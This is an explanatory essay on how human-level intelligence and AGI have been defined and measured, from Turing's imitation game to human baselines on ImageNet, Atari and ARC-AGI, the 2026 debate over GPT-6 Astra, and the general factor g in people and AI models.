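# Human-level intelligence as a target for AI, and how much room lies above it

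## What "human-level intelligence" has meant

Human-level intelligence is the ability to perform cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, planning, learning and using language, as well as people do. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have pursued it since the field began in the 1950s, and it is now the stated goal of the leading AI companies. The single threshold that the phrase implies is hard to place, because people differ greatly from one another and the same person can be excellent at one task and poor at another.

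The remaining questions are whether a single level of ability counts as "human", so that a machine could reach it on a particular day, and how far above that level machines could go.

How much room lies above human-level intelligence depends on which humans and which tasks define that level. In chess, if human level means the play of an ordinary adult who knows the rules, a good club player is already some way above it and a world champion is far above it, so human players already cover much of the range above human level. If it means the play of the world champion, the only room left is the gap between the champion and perfect play. Someone who thinks there is enormous room above human intelligence and someone who thinks people are already near the limit may both be right if they have different humans and tasks in mind.

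The usual case for a lot of room above human-level intelligence, called the headroom argument, starts from the limits of the human brain. The brain runs on slow neurons, the nerve cells that carry and combine signals. It had to fit through a birth canal, and it has a narrow working memory, the information a mind can hold and manipulate at once. According to the argument, the human level is therefore where evolution happened to leave us, not the upper limit of intelligence. Machines share none of these constraints, so there is little reason to expect them to stall at that level. Versions of the argument appear in Luke Muehlhauser's essay *Plenty of Room Above Us* and in *The Problem* from MIRI, a research institute that warns of the dangers of advanced AI.

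### From conversation to paid work

The British mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to be worth discussing, so in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Typing hid voices and looks, so that only intellectual abilities would count. In the version that later became standard, known as the Turing test, a judge converses with one person and one machine and has to pick out the person.

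Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling it from a human after five minutes of questions. In 2025 GPT-4.5 passed the test decisively, and the result barely made the news, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. GPT-4.5 is a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions and hold conversations.

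In Turing's imitation game, a machine can lose by being better than a person as well as by being worse, so the game cannot measure how far a machine exceeds human level. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The answer, given after about thirty seconds, is 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing later explained that a machine built for the game would make mistakes on purpose, because flawless arithmetic would give it away. He also conceded that a machine might think in a way very unlike a person's and fail for that reason alone. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it need not trouble us if a machine can play the game well.

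For a while chess looked like a better measure. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) quotes the AI pioneer Allen Newell and colleagues, who wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. They cautioned that a machine might instead play superbly by a method quite unlike human thought, as a wheel differs from a leg, but they saw no such method coming. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used such a method. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) points out that nobody could apply its skill to any other problem without substantial reprogramming.

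Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of the field, suggested a broader measure in 2005. His "employment test", as Nilsson (2010) later described it, measures progress by the fraction of paid jobs, skilled and unskilled, that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson settled for the ability to automate these jobs, whether or not employers actually replace anyone, partly because many present jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did.

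This test fixes the main fault of the imitation game, because a machine isn't penalized for being too good, and it gives a number instead of a pass or a fail. It also changes the human standard, since a full score means matching a whole workforce rather than the one person in Turing's game. MIRI considered turning the test into a vocational exam for each important job and noted that probably no single person could pass a long list of them.

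Pat Hayes and Ken Ford of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida rejected human-level intelligence as a goal. They argued that programs already outdid people in many areas, so matching people was too modest an aim. They added that aeroplanes fly without mimicking birds and that there is no shortage of humans. Nilsson answered that people would always buy machines that were cheaper than workers, and that scientists would keep building models of the brain to understand it. Both replies seem right as predictions of what people would do. But Hayes and Ford's objection combines two separate complaints, that AI need not work the way people do and that it should aim to perform better than they do.

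### Thinking like people and doing as well as people

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) distinguishes human-like intelligence from human-level intelligence. A system has human-like intelligence if it thinks by processes comparable to people's, and human-level intelligence if it thinks as well as people do, by any process. Neither implies the other, and the history of AI has examples of each alone.

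The checkers program Chinook reached human level without playing the way people do. In 1994 it drew six games in a row with the champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of ill health. Chinook searched ahead through possible moves and looked up endgames in a database. Nilsson reports that the database held the outcomes of more than 39 trillion positions by the time Chinook's makers had proved that a player who makes no mistakes can always get at least a draw.

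Conversely, a program can resemble part of the human brain and still fall far short of what a human can do. Nilsson describes programs that several researchers modelled on the layered organisation of the brain's cortex. These programs built increasingly abstract features from raw pixels and learned to recognise images whatever their size or angle. As of 2009, Nilsson knew of no attempt to make them do anything beyond perception.

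John McCarthy, who wrote the proposal for the 1956 workshop that launched the field, saw simulating the human intellect and writing programs that match its behaviour as rival routes to the same goal. He thought each should eventually succeed and that it was "more a race" than a choice. The behavioural approach is ahead so far, and most definitions of human level, including Turing's and Nilsson's, concern only performance.

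Subasioglu and Subasioglu think this is a mistake. They object partly to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, with scoring rules, that researchers use to compare systems. No one calls an adult unintelligent for failing questions on an unfamiliar subject. A language model's low score may likewise come from a lack of exposure or a lack of ability, and a high score may only show that the material was in its training text.

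This is a good objection to reading a benchmark score as a measure of some inner capacity. It has less force against the simpler question of whether a machine can do a task as well as a person, because then it only matters that the work gets done. Exposure to training text also can't account for solutions to problems that nobody had solved before. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent results of that sort, including a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers.

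### AGI and what lies above it

Most of this argument now uses the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in 1997, but it became widespread through a later, separate suggestion. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the working title "Real AI", which seemed likely to cause offence. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he asked friends for a better title, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but had nothing better.

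In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that the term AGI caught on among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a put-down of everyone else's work. Some early proposals included physical tasks. In Goertzel's "coffee test", a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house and work out how to make coffee. When robots went on struggling with ordinary objects, Mitchell says, the usual definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks and were limited to cognitive ones, and then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. This covers much less than Nilsson's list, which included manual labour.

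OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the best-known definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), describing it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is close to Nilsson's test, but it requires machines to do better than people rather than just do the jobs acceptably. A machine exactly as good as a human worker at every job in the economy would get a perfect score on Nilsson's test but would not be AGI under the charter. The charter doesn't specify whether the system must outperform the average worker or the best one.

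The definition of AGI has mattered commercially because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend in part on whether OpenAI has reached it. Subasioglu and Subasioglu cite reports that the two companies once defined AGI as systems that generate more than $100 billion in profit, a threshold that does not measure intelligence. Under an agreement revised in October 2025, a panel of experts must verify any announcement by OpenAI that it has reached AGI.

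In September 2026, OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived or become imminent with its new model, Astra. The science journalist George Musser collected reactions in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came years ago with the first large language models, because they were general even when they were barely articulate. This view treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while an early chatbot was general but poor. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, holds that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. Goertzel gets more done with Astra but finds that it lacks a creative spark, and he told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point." These people could agree on everything Astra can and cannot do and still disagree about whether it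 is AGI.

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, offer working definitions of AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI). They define AGI as a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, which corresponds to one level on an earlier DeepMind scale of AGI. An ASI must be superhuman across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest, so a program that excels only at Go does not count. As a concrete standard, they propose that an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and should need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could in principle match any ASI by building one of their own and giving it the problem.

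The gap between these two definitions is huge. Even ten thousand experts working for ten years put in 100,000 person-years, or about 2,500 forty-year careers, and the machine would have about a year to beat them. A system as good as a competent professional in every occupation would fall between the two definitions, as would one that outdid the best living person in every field but not a large laboratory. On most readings, so would AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it. Genewein and colleagues mention one such case, a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks and no higher, and acknowledge that it would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. They draw no finer distinctions because their report does not need them, but readers need them to understand a claim that machines will soon pass "human level", which could refer to almost any point between the two definitions.

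A machine might cover part of the distance just by running many copies of itself. Software is easy to copy, and Genewein and colleagues would count a collective of millions of instances as a single ASI. Copying probably would not be enough if every copy were average. Ten thousand random people would include a few with a gift for physics, who could spend the ten years developing it, whereas ten thousand copies of one average system would all be average at physics. However, Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be far above the median on many tasks when it has only just reached the median on most others, because current models are already superhuman in many respects.

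## Choosing the human baseline: which people, tasks and tools

Whether a machine matches people on a test can depend on which score counts as the human one. In ARC-AGI, a family of puzzle tests that the computer scientist François Chollet began in 2019, the test-taker works out a pattern from a few examples of coloured squares on a grid, then fills in a new grid (Science News, *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*). *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' report on that year's contest, treats the second version of the test as fully solvable by people because at least two people solved each puzzle. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), by Margondai, Rader and colleagues, reports that only 62 per cent of the 13,405 recorded attempts succeeded. A machine that solved 80 per cent of the puzzles would fall below the 100 per cent baseline but above the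 62 per cent one.

Both figures are sound. The 100 per cent is the score of a group in which each puzzle goes to someone who can solve it, and the 62 per cent is roughly the chance that one person solves one puzzle. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of human performance on the original test, reports both an average and a "human best", the share of tasks that at least one participant solved.

The choice of people matters just as much. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the original ARC-AGI test had no official human baseline for its hidden puzzles, only an initial trial in which two people scored 97 and 98 per cent. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on AI systems that play visual games, compares its results with human references from three benchmarks. One comes from members of the public playing each game for the first time, one from 106 people recruited online, and one from 16 adults who all had at least a bachelor's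 degree. Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that the definitions of AGI from Microsoft, OpenAI and Google don't settle the choice, since each could refer to the best person at a task, a random person or an average over humanity.

The time allowed for a task can change whether people or AI systems score higher. Margondai and colleagues note that on a set of AI research tasks, the best AI agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the human experts scored twice as high as the agents.

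Taking away people's usual tools can make a human baseline misleadingly low. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which an AI system correctly diagnosed 80 to 85.5 per cent of 304 published medical cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20 per cent. The cases were unusually hard, the doctors were generalists, and the researchers had barred them from using search engines or asking colleagues. In a clinic, a doctor with such a patient would look things up and consult a specialist.

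A human baseline also depends on how hard people try. The makers of the third ARC-AGI test paid participants $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). They excluded the sessions of a few participants who raced through the games and abandoned the hard ones. The exclusion is sensible, but it means the baseline describes people who were making an effort.

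### Whether "human level" means anything

Some critics think these gaps make the phrase meaningless. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that "human" is an ill-defined comparison class, because people differ by individual, culture, stage of development, education and access to tools. There is also no standard set of tasks, no agreed way to combine different abilities into one score, and no fixed amount of time or computing power to allow. The sentence "this system performs at the level of a human" therefore has no definite meaning. Majumdar concludes that unqualified claims about AGI are undefined, a stronger complaint than calling them false.

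Majumdar's remedy is to attach four things to every such claim: a family of tasks, a probability distribution μ that gives the weight of each task, a performance measure Π, and a budget of resources B. The generality of a system A is then its average performance over tasks τ drawn from μ:

G(A) = E[Π(τ, A; B)]

Whether a machine outscores a person overall can depend on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose a machine scores 0.9 on programming and 0.4 on planning events, while a person scores 0.5 and 0.7. If programming makes up a share w of the tasks and event planning the rest, the machine averages 0.4 + 0.5w and the person averages 0.7 − 0.2w. The machine has the higher average when w is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

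Majumdar also proves that a system can stop counting as an AGI after a tiny change in the mix of tasks. This can happen only to a system very close to the pass mark, and any pass mark has the same effect. If scores run from 0 to 1, moving one per cent of the weight from some tasks to others changes the average by at most 0.01.

A precise claim needs these details, but a claim without them can still be meaningful. "Taller than a human" doesn't specify which humans or at what age, yet a giraffe is taller than a human. The missing details matter only when reasonable ways of filling them in give different answers, as has happened with some of the best-known claims in AI.

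### Two famous baselines

The ImageNet contest made neural networks dominant in computer vision. For each photograph, a program made five guesses from a list of 1,000 categories, and it counted as an error if none was right. Olga Russakovsky and colleagues, who ran the contest, reported results from two people for comparison in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2015). The first practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1 per cent wrong. The second practised on 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0 per cent wrong. Practice probably mattered a lot, since the categories include about 120 breeds of dog.

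GoogLeNet, Google's winning program of 2014, got 6.8 per cent of the first person's images wrong and 5.8 per cent of the second person's. It made slightly more errors than the first person and fewer than half as many as the second. But the figure people remembered was the first person's error rate, 5.1 per cent. In February 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94 per cent and announced that they had surpassed human-level performance. Their human baseline was one well-practised person, and the margin was 0.16 percentage points. With only 1,500 images, chance alone could easily have moved that person's score by half a point.

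The Atari baseline had a different problem. In 2015 DeepMind published a program, DQN, that learned to play 49 old video games from the pixels on the screen. For comparison, a professional games tester practised each game for about two hours and then played about 20 rounds of it, each lasting at most five minutes, with the sound off. DeepMind put every game on a common scale, where 0 per cent was the score from pressing buttons at random and 100 per cent was the tester's score:

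normalised score = (program − random) / (tester − random)

In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, random play scores about 2, the tester scored 32 and DQN scored 401, which put DQN at more than 1,300 per cent of human level. Marin Toromanoff, Emilie Wirbel and Fabien Moutarde compared the tester with the best human scores in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019). Measured against the Breakout record of 864, DQN drops to 46 per cent of human level. The gap between the tester and the record was far larger in Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game, where the tester scored about 4,400 and the record is about 1.2 million. Toromanoff and colleagues concluded that earlier claims of superhuman play might not be accurate.

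World records are also biased, because they come from enthusiasts who have spent years on one game, and a record run can last for hours where the tester had five minutes. The tester fairly represents a capable person who is new to a game, while the record is a fair measure of what people can achieve at it, so it was a mistake to call a program superhuman for beating the tester. The tester's scores remained the standard anyway, and when DeepMind's Agent57 passed them on all 57 games of a larger set in 2020, the company presented this as beating the human benchmark.

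Weak baselines persisted after these two cases. Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues (2025) used a checklist based on measurement theory to review 115 human baselines from evaluations of recent AI models. They concluded that the usual methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure how people and models differ. Survey researchers would recommend most of the same practices, such as deciding in advance which population the baseline is meant to represent and giving people and models the same task.

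### Percentiles and whole populations

"Human level" can be made more precise by dividing it into several levels and saying which people each one refers to. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the *Levels of AGI* scale, which does this with percentiles. An "emerging" system matches or somewhat outperforms an unskilled person. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th, and a "virtuoso" system the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The scale rates breadth separately, so a chess program can be superhuman but narrow, while a chatbot is emerging but general.

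The scale replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a machine has reached AGI with a question of degree, and it specifies the comparison group. The word "skilled" is easy to miss, though. Genewein and colleagues equate their own standard for AGI, the median person, with "competent". The median person and the median skilled person are about the same at everyday tasks that nearly everyone practises, but very different at translating Portuguese into English, which the median person on Earth can't do at all. A machine could therefore outperform the median person on thousands of specialised tasks while being worse than almost anyone who does them for a living.

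Fletcher and Khan object that the percentile scale leaves open which tasks count and how to sample them. The scale also doesn't distinguish a system that just beats the best person from one that is a thousand times better, since both count as superhuman.

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, and colleagues have worked on scales that grade a task by how rare the people who can do it are in the whole human population. If each step is a factor of ten, one person in ten can do a task at level 1, one in a hundred a task at level 2, and one in a million a task at level 6. Because the reference group is the same for every task, a level means the same thing in geometry as in reading. The scale also spreads out the top of the range, where percentiles bunch together. With about eight billion people alive, it reaches almost to level 10, and higher levels require extrapolation.

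Nobody can test eight billion people, so such a scale relies on estimating the world's performance from that of the students and volunteers who take tests. A more serious problem is that a skill can be rare without being hard. Fewer than one person in five thousand speaks Welsh, which would put the language above level 3, yet small children in Wales learn it easily. A population scale therefore works best for tasks that most people have had a chance to learn. For specialised skills, Morris and colleagues' comparison with people who have learned the skill is more useful.

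### People with tools

Percentiles still don't specify which tools people may use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this omission undermines the whole comparison. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people working with its help. People today differ little biologically from people who lived before modern technology, but knowledge and tools have made them able to change the planet's climate. On this view AI is one more tool, so a person using it can do whatever it can do.

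The obvious objection is that an AI can almost never win this comparison, because people working with it can always accept its answer and so should never do worse than the AI alone. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess the human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, in which case the team matches the AI only because the AI chooses the moves. Their argument therefore also requires that chess be unusual and that people add something in most real work. They make this claim and support it with a testable prediction about forecasting.

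A person working with an AI may not even do as well as the AI alone. Margondai and colleagues report that in experiments, the combination often does worse than the stronger partner alone. People clearly don't always know when to defer. But most of those experiments used simple systems that predate current language models, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

Genewein and colleagues avoid the same problem in their standard for superintelligence by allowing the human experts only the technology of 2010. The date is arbitrary, but the standard needs one. The experts would still have search engines, spreadsheets and chess programs stronger than any grandmaster, so in chess the standard is already higher than any unaided human could reach.

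They also consider a definition based on "human obsolescence", under which an AI is superintelligent when it does practically as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. They set it aside because it might be much harder to meet than their own definition, since people may be able to extend their abilities with AI for a long time. It also suggests that people would no longer matter, although someone would still have to put the results to use. However, this definition measures how much the people contribute, which Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison leaves out.

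The right baseline depends on the question. If the question is whether people will still have useful work, or whether they can keep control of AI, the relevant comparison is between AI alone and people who have AI. Measuring how far a machine's abilities extend beyond human ones requires comparing it with people working without it, because otherwise their results would also reflect the machine's abilities.

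### Judging GPT-6 Astra

All these choices came up at once in September 2026. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes chips for training AI, posted "AGI has arrived". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that this was Huang's second such announcement of the year.

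The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test, and checks Astra's results against many of the tests researchers have proposed. Whether Astra qualifies as AGI depends heavily on which test is used.

Astra very likely qualifies by Turing's test. The AGI Society bases this judgment on results from earlier GPT models, and it would be odd if a much stronger model could not do what GPT-4.5 did.

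There is also a good case that Astra meets Genewein and colleagues' definition, which sets the bar at the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems that the median person could not answer. It also completed 72.6 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs. Whether Astra matches the median person on most cognitive tasks is still in doubt, because nobody has tested it and a representative group of people on a fair sample of them.

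OpenAI's own charter sets a higher standard, since the system must outperform people at most economically valuable work. Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench and 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, two tests of practical work. Without human scores for comparison, we can't tell whether Astra meets the standard, because a good employee might do better or worse than 41.4 per cent. If the work includes manual jobs, as it did for Nilsson, Astra surely doesn't meet it. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that robots succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks.

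Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage set a much harder test, in which a system must complete at least eight of ten tasks. The tasks include writing books of Pulitzer quality and making discoveries of Nobel quality. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. This seems right if AGI means an ordinary person's abilities, because hardly anyone alive could write such a book or make such a discovery.

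The comparison also depends on which AI system is being tested. At about the same time, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The AGI Society points out that a stronger internal model found the proof and Astra only formalised and checked it. The proof is therefore evidence of what OpenAI can build rather than of what Astra can do.

The most detailed comparison of Astra with people comes from ARC-AGI-3, and it produced two scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. The test consists of small games on a grid, and the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score on each level is the square of the ratio of human moves to machine moves, so a machine that takes twice as many moves as the human baseline gets 25 per cent. Thinking does not lower the score, and an unfinished level scores zero.

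On ARC-AGI-3, a score of 100 per cent represents a typical successful player. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the organisers kept it if at least two of them finished every level. For each level, they ranked the people who had completed it and used the middle person's result as the baseline, or the result just below the middle if the number was even. People who got stuck on a level had no effect on its baseline, so on the hardest levels the baseline might be the result of the slower of only two people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

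The gap between Astra's two scores comes from the harness, the software that shows the model each screen and passes back its move. With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The other harness, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it grows too long. The two headline scores also came from different settings for how much the model thinks, but at the same "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter. OpenAI found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history.

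In one respect, the adapter is closer than the standard harness to the conditions the human testers had. They had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. Playing with the standard harness is more like having a notebook and no memory of your own thoughts. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, defends the standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and because the foundation thinks a real AGI should manage with such a plain interface. That is a good reason to use it when comparing models with one another, but a weaker one when comparing them with people. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9 per cent figure.

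With the adapter and the highest setting, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. But the run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while the human testers cost about $13 per game before bonuses. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra has achieved it. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, which much of life lacks. The computer scientist Toby Walsh says in Information Age that there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because the "G" stands for "general".

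### A clear destination from far away

Brockman seems comfortable with this vagueness. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he recalls that OpenAI once expected a moment when everyone would agree AGI had arrived, and says "it hasn't played out like that at all." People have their own definitions, and he expects the previous model, Astra or the next one will cross most people's threshold.

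Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, compares heading for AGI to driving to the Bay Area. The destination is clear from far away and becomes vague only as you arrive. A driver leaving New York doesn't need to know whether the trip will end in San Francisco, Oakland or San Jose, because all three are in the same direction and close together compared with the distance still to go.

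AGI could be a meaningful goal without an exact human baseline. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, it fell short of human-level intelligence under any reasonable definition, just as a giraffe is tall compared with any reasonable choice of humans. Researchers could aim for human level without agreeing on whether that meant the median person or an expert. They could also plan for the effects of reaching it, as long as the plans didn't depend on the exact day it happened.

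A rough definition of human-level AI is not enough when a contract or law depends on it. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Microsoft called for a panel of experts to verify any announcement of AGI, and no panel could do that without a more precise definition. The AGI definition seems to have dropped out of the agreement since then, as the interviewer for Stratechery remarked to Brockman. A law that applied only to systems above human level would run into the same difficulty. It is reasonable to ask for a precise definition in these cases, even if it wasn't twenty years earlier.

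Irving's comparison also assumes that the possible destinations, which stand for definitions of AGI, are close together. With Astra they are far apart. A system that solves nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems may be years past one definition of AGI and still a long way from another that includes housework. Some of the people in this argument are using a definition that has already been met, while others are using one that hasn't.

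The same reasoning applies to the room above human level. Whether the baseline is an average person or a champion matters a great deal when the best possible performance is close to what people can do, and little when it is far beyond that. In Breakout, the human record of 864 is also the highest score the game allows, so the best player has no room to improve, while the tester DeepMind used as its human baseline could have scored 27 times as much.

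## Whether intelligence can be measured on one scale

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than most to be quick at arithmetic and good at picturing shapes from another angle. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that psychologists have since found the same pattern across many sets of tests, populations and cultures. Spearman attributed the pattern to a single quantity, general intelligence, now called the general factor or g. If machines could have more of the same quantity, intelligence would form one scale, and human level would be a range on it.

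Psychologists extract g by factor analysis, a family of statistical methods for finding what a set of measurements has in common. In a simple version, the analyst takes many people's scores on K tests, rescales them so that every test has the same spread, and finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from person to person. The share of the total variation that this sum accounts for shows how close the tests come to measuring a single thing. If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, then

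share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.4, the largest single factor accounts for 46 per cent of the variation in scores. If the tests were unrelated, it would account for 10 per cent. Krakauer puts the usual figure for people at 40 to 60 per cent, so the general factor, g, accounts for about half of the differences between people on these tests and leaves plenty of room for individual strengths and weaknesses.

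The g factor works well for ranking people. It predicts job performance, educational attainment and health. It also depends very little on which tests are used, since versions of g from separately built sets of tests correlate above 0.95.

Krakauer separates psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity such as neural efficiency that would cause the pattern. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the pattern can arise without any such capacity. Suppose the mind contains 100 small, independent abilities and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Two tests will share about 36 abilities, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6, although none of the 100 abilities is general. In more recent theories, the pattern also arises without a single underlying capacity, because abilities help one another grow as a child develops.

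This dispute matters for machines. If g were a single capacity like processing speed, engineers could build a machine with more of it and expect every ability to rise. If Thomson was right, g reflects how human minds are built, and a machine built differently need not follow the same pattern.

In people, fast and accurate arithmetic is some evidence of a good vocabulary, but a pocket calculator's arithmetic isn't evidence of any other ability. Factor analysis also gives little weight to abilities that everyone has. Nearly all adults can recognise a friend's face, so differences in face recognition barely affect g, the general factor. A machine that couldn't recognise faces could still get a high score on a test built to measure g in people. Krakauer cites evidence of a general factor in mice, but that factor ranks mice against other mice and doesn't measure how far a clever mouse is below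 a person.

The psychologist Gary Lupyan doubts that g measures intelligence even in people. Lupyan told Scientific American that IQ tests are snapshots of current cultural values and conditions. Teenagers who pass calculus can do something that people a few hundred years ago couldn't, but they aren't necessarily more intelligent than the adults of that time, who had learned other things. This is a good objection to comparing people from different centuries, but it is weaker for people who grew up in the same country with similar schooling, because the correlations between their test scores still need an explanation. Comparing a person with a language model is much more like comparing people from different centuries, because no person has had anything like a language model's education.

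Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told the magazine that general intelligence doesn't exist, in machines or in nature. Different problems need different abilities, and these can conflict. Young children learn fast and flexibly because their minds are changing so quickly, which also makes them poor long-term planners. This is compatible with Spearman's finding that abilities go together, because two abilities can rise together among minds of one kind and still trade off between kinds. Spearman's correlations compare people with others of a similar kind, while Gopnik is comparing minds at different stages of life.

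### A common factor among AI models

Researchers can run the same analysis on AI models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. Krakauer collected the scores of 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half the scores were missing, but 19 models had results on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One common factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation among those 19 models. In an earlier analysis of 591 models and 12 benchmarks by Ilić and Gignac, the figure was about 66 per cent.

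Much of the gap between this 90 per cent and the 40 to 60 per cent usual in people comes from how Krakauer's sample was made up, so the higher figure is weaker evidence that AI models sit on one scale than it might seem. Later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, so pooling releases from different years is like testing six-year-olds and ten-year-olds together. The older children would do better at reading, arithmetic and drawing alike, which would raise every correlation. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the common factor's share fell to 77 per cent. Companies also train their models on overlapping text and aim at the same well-known benchmarks, which could produce correlations even without a shared ability.

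Krakauer's title refers to a decline in the common factor. Among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, this factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation on four benchmarks. The share was 80 per cent for the next six months and 64 per cent after that, when companies began selling reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer attributes the decline to companies starting to specialise, after all of them had relied on larger models and more data. This is plausible, but the last figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer found only one significant factor in every group large enough to test.

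Krakauer also reports that abilities trade off against each other once the common factor is removed. Seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks then have negative correlations, and the average across all ten is −0.24. But an average close to this is almost guaranteed even if abilities don't trade off. The five benchmarks carry nearly equal weight in the common factor, so removing it leaves each model's deviations from its own average, which must add up to about zero. Five sets of such deviations with similar spreads must have an average correlation of about −1/4. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, so models do seem to differ in their mix of abilities as well as in overall level.

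A fixed set of benchmarks can't measure AI progress for long, because models reach the maximum scores. On MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Scores much above 93 per cent are impossible without cheating, since about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors.

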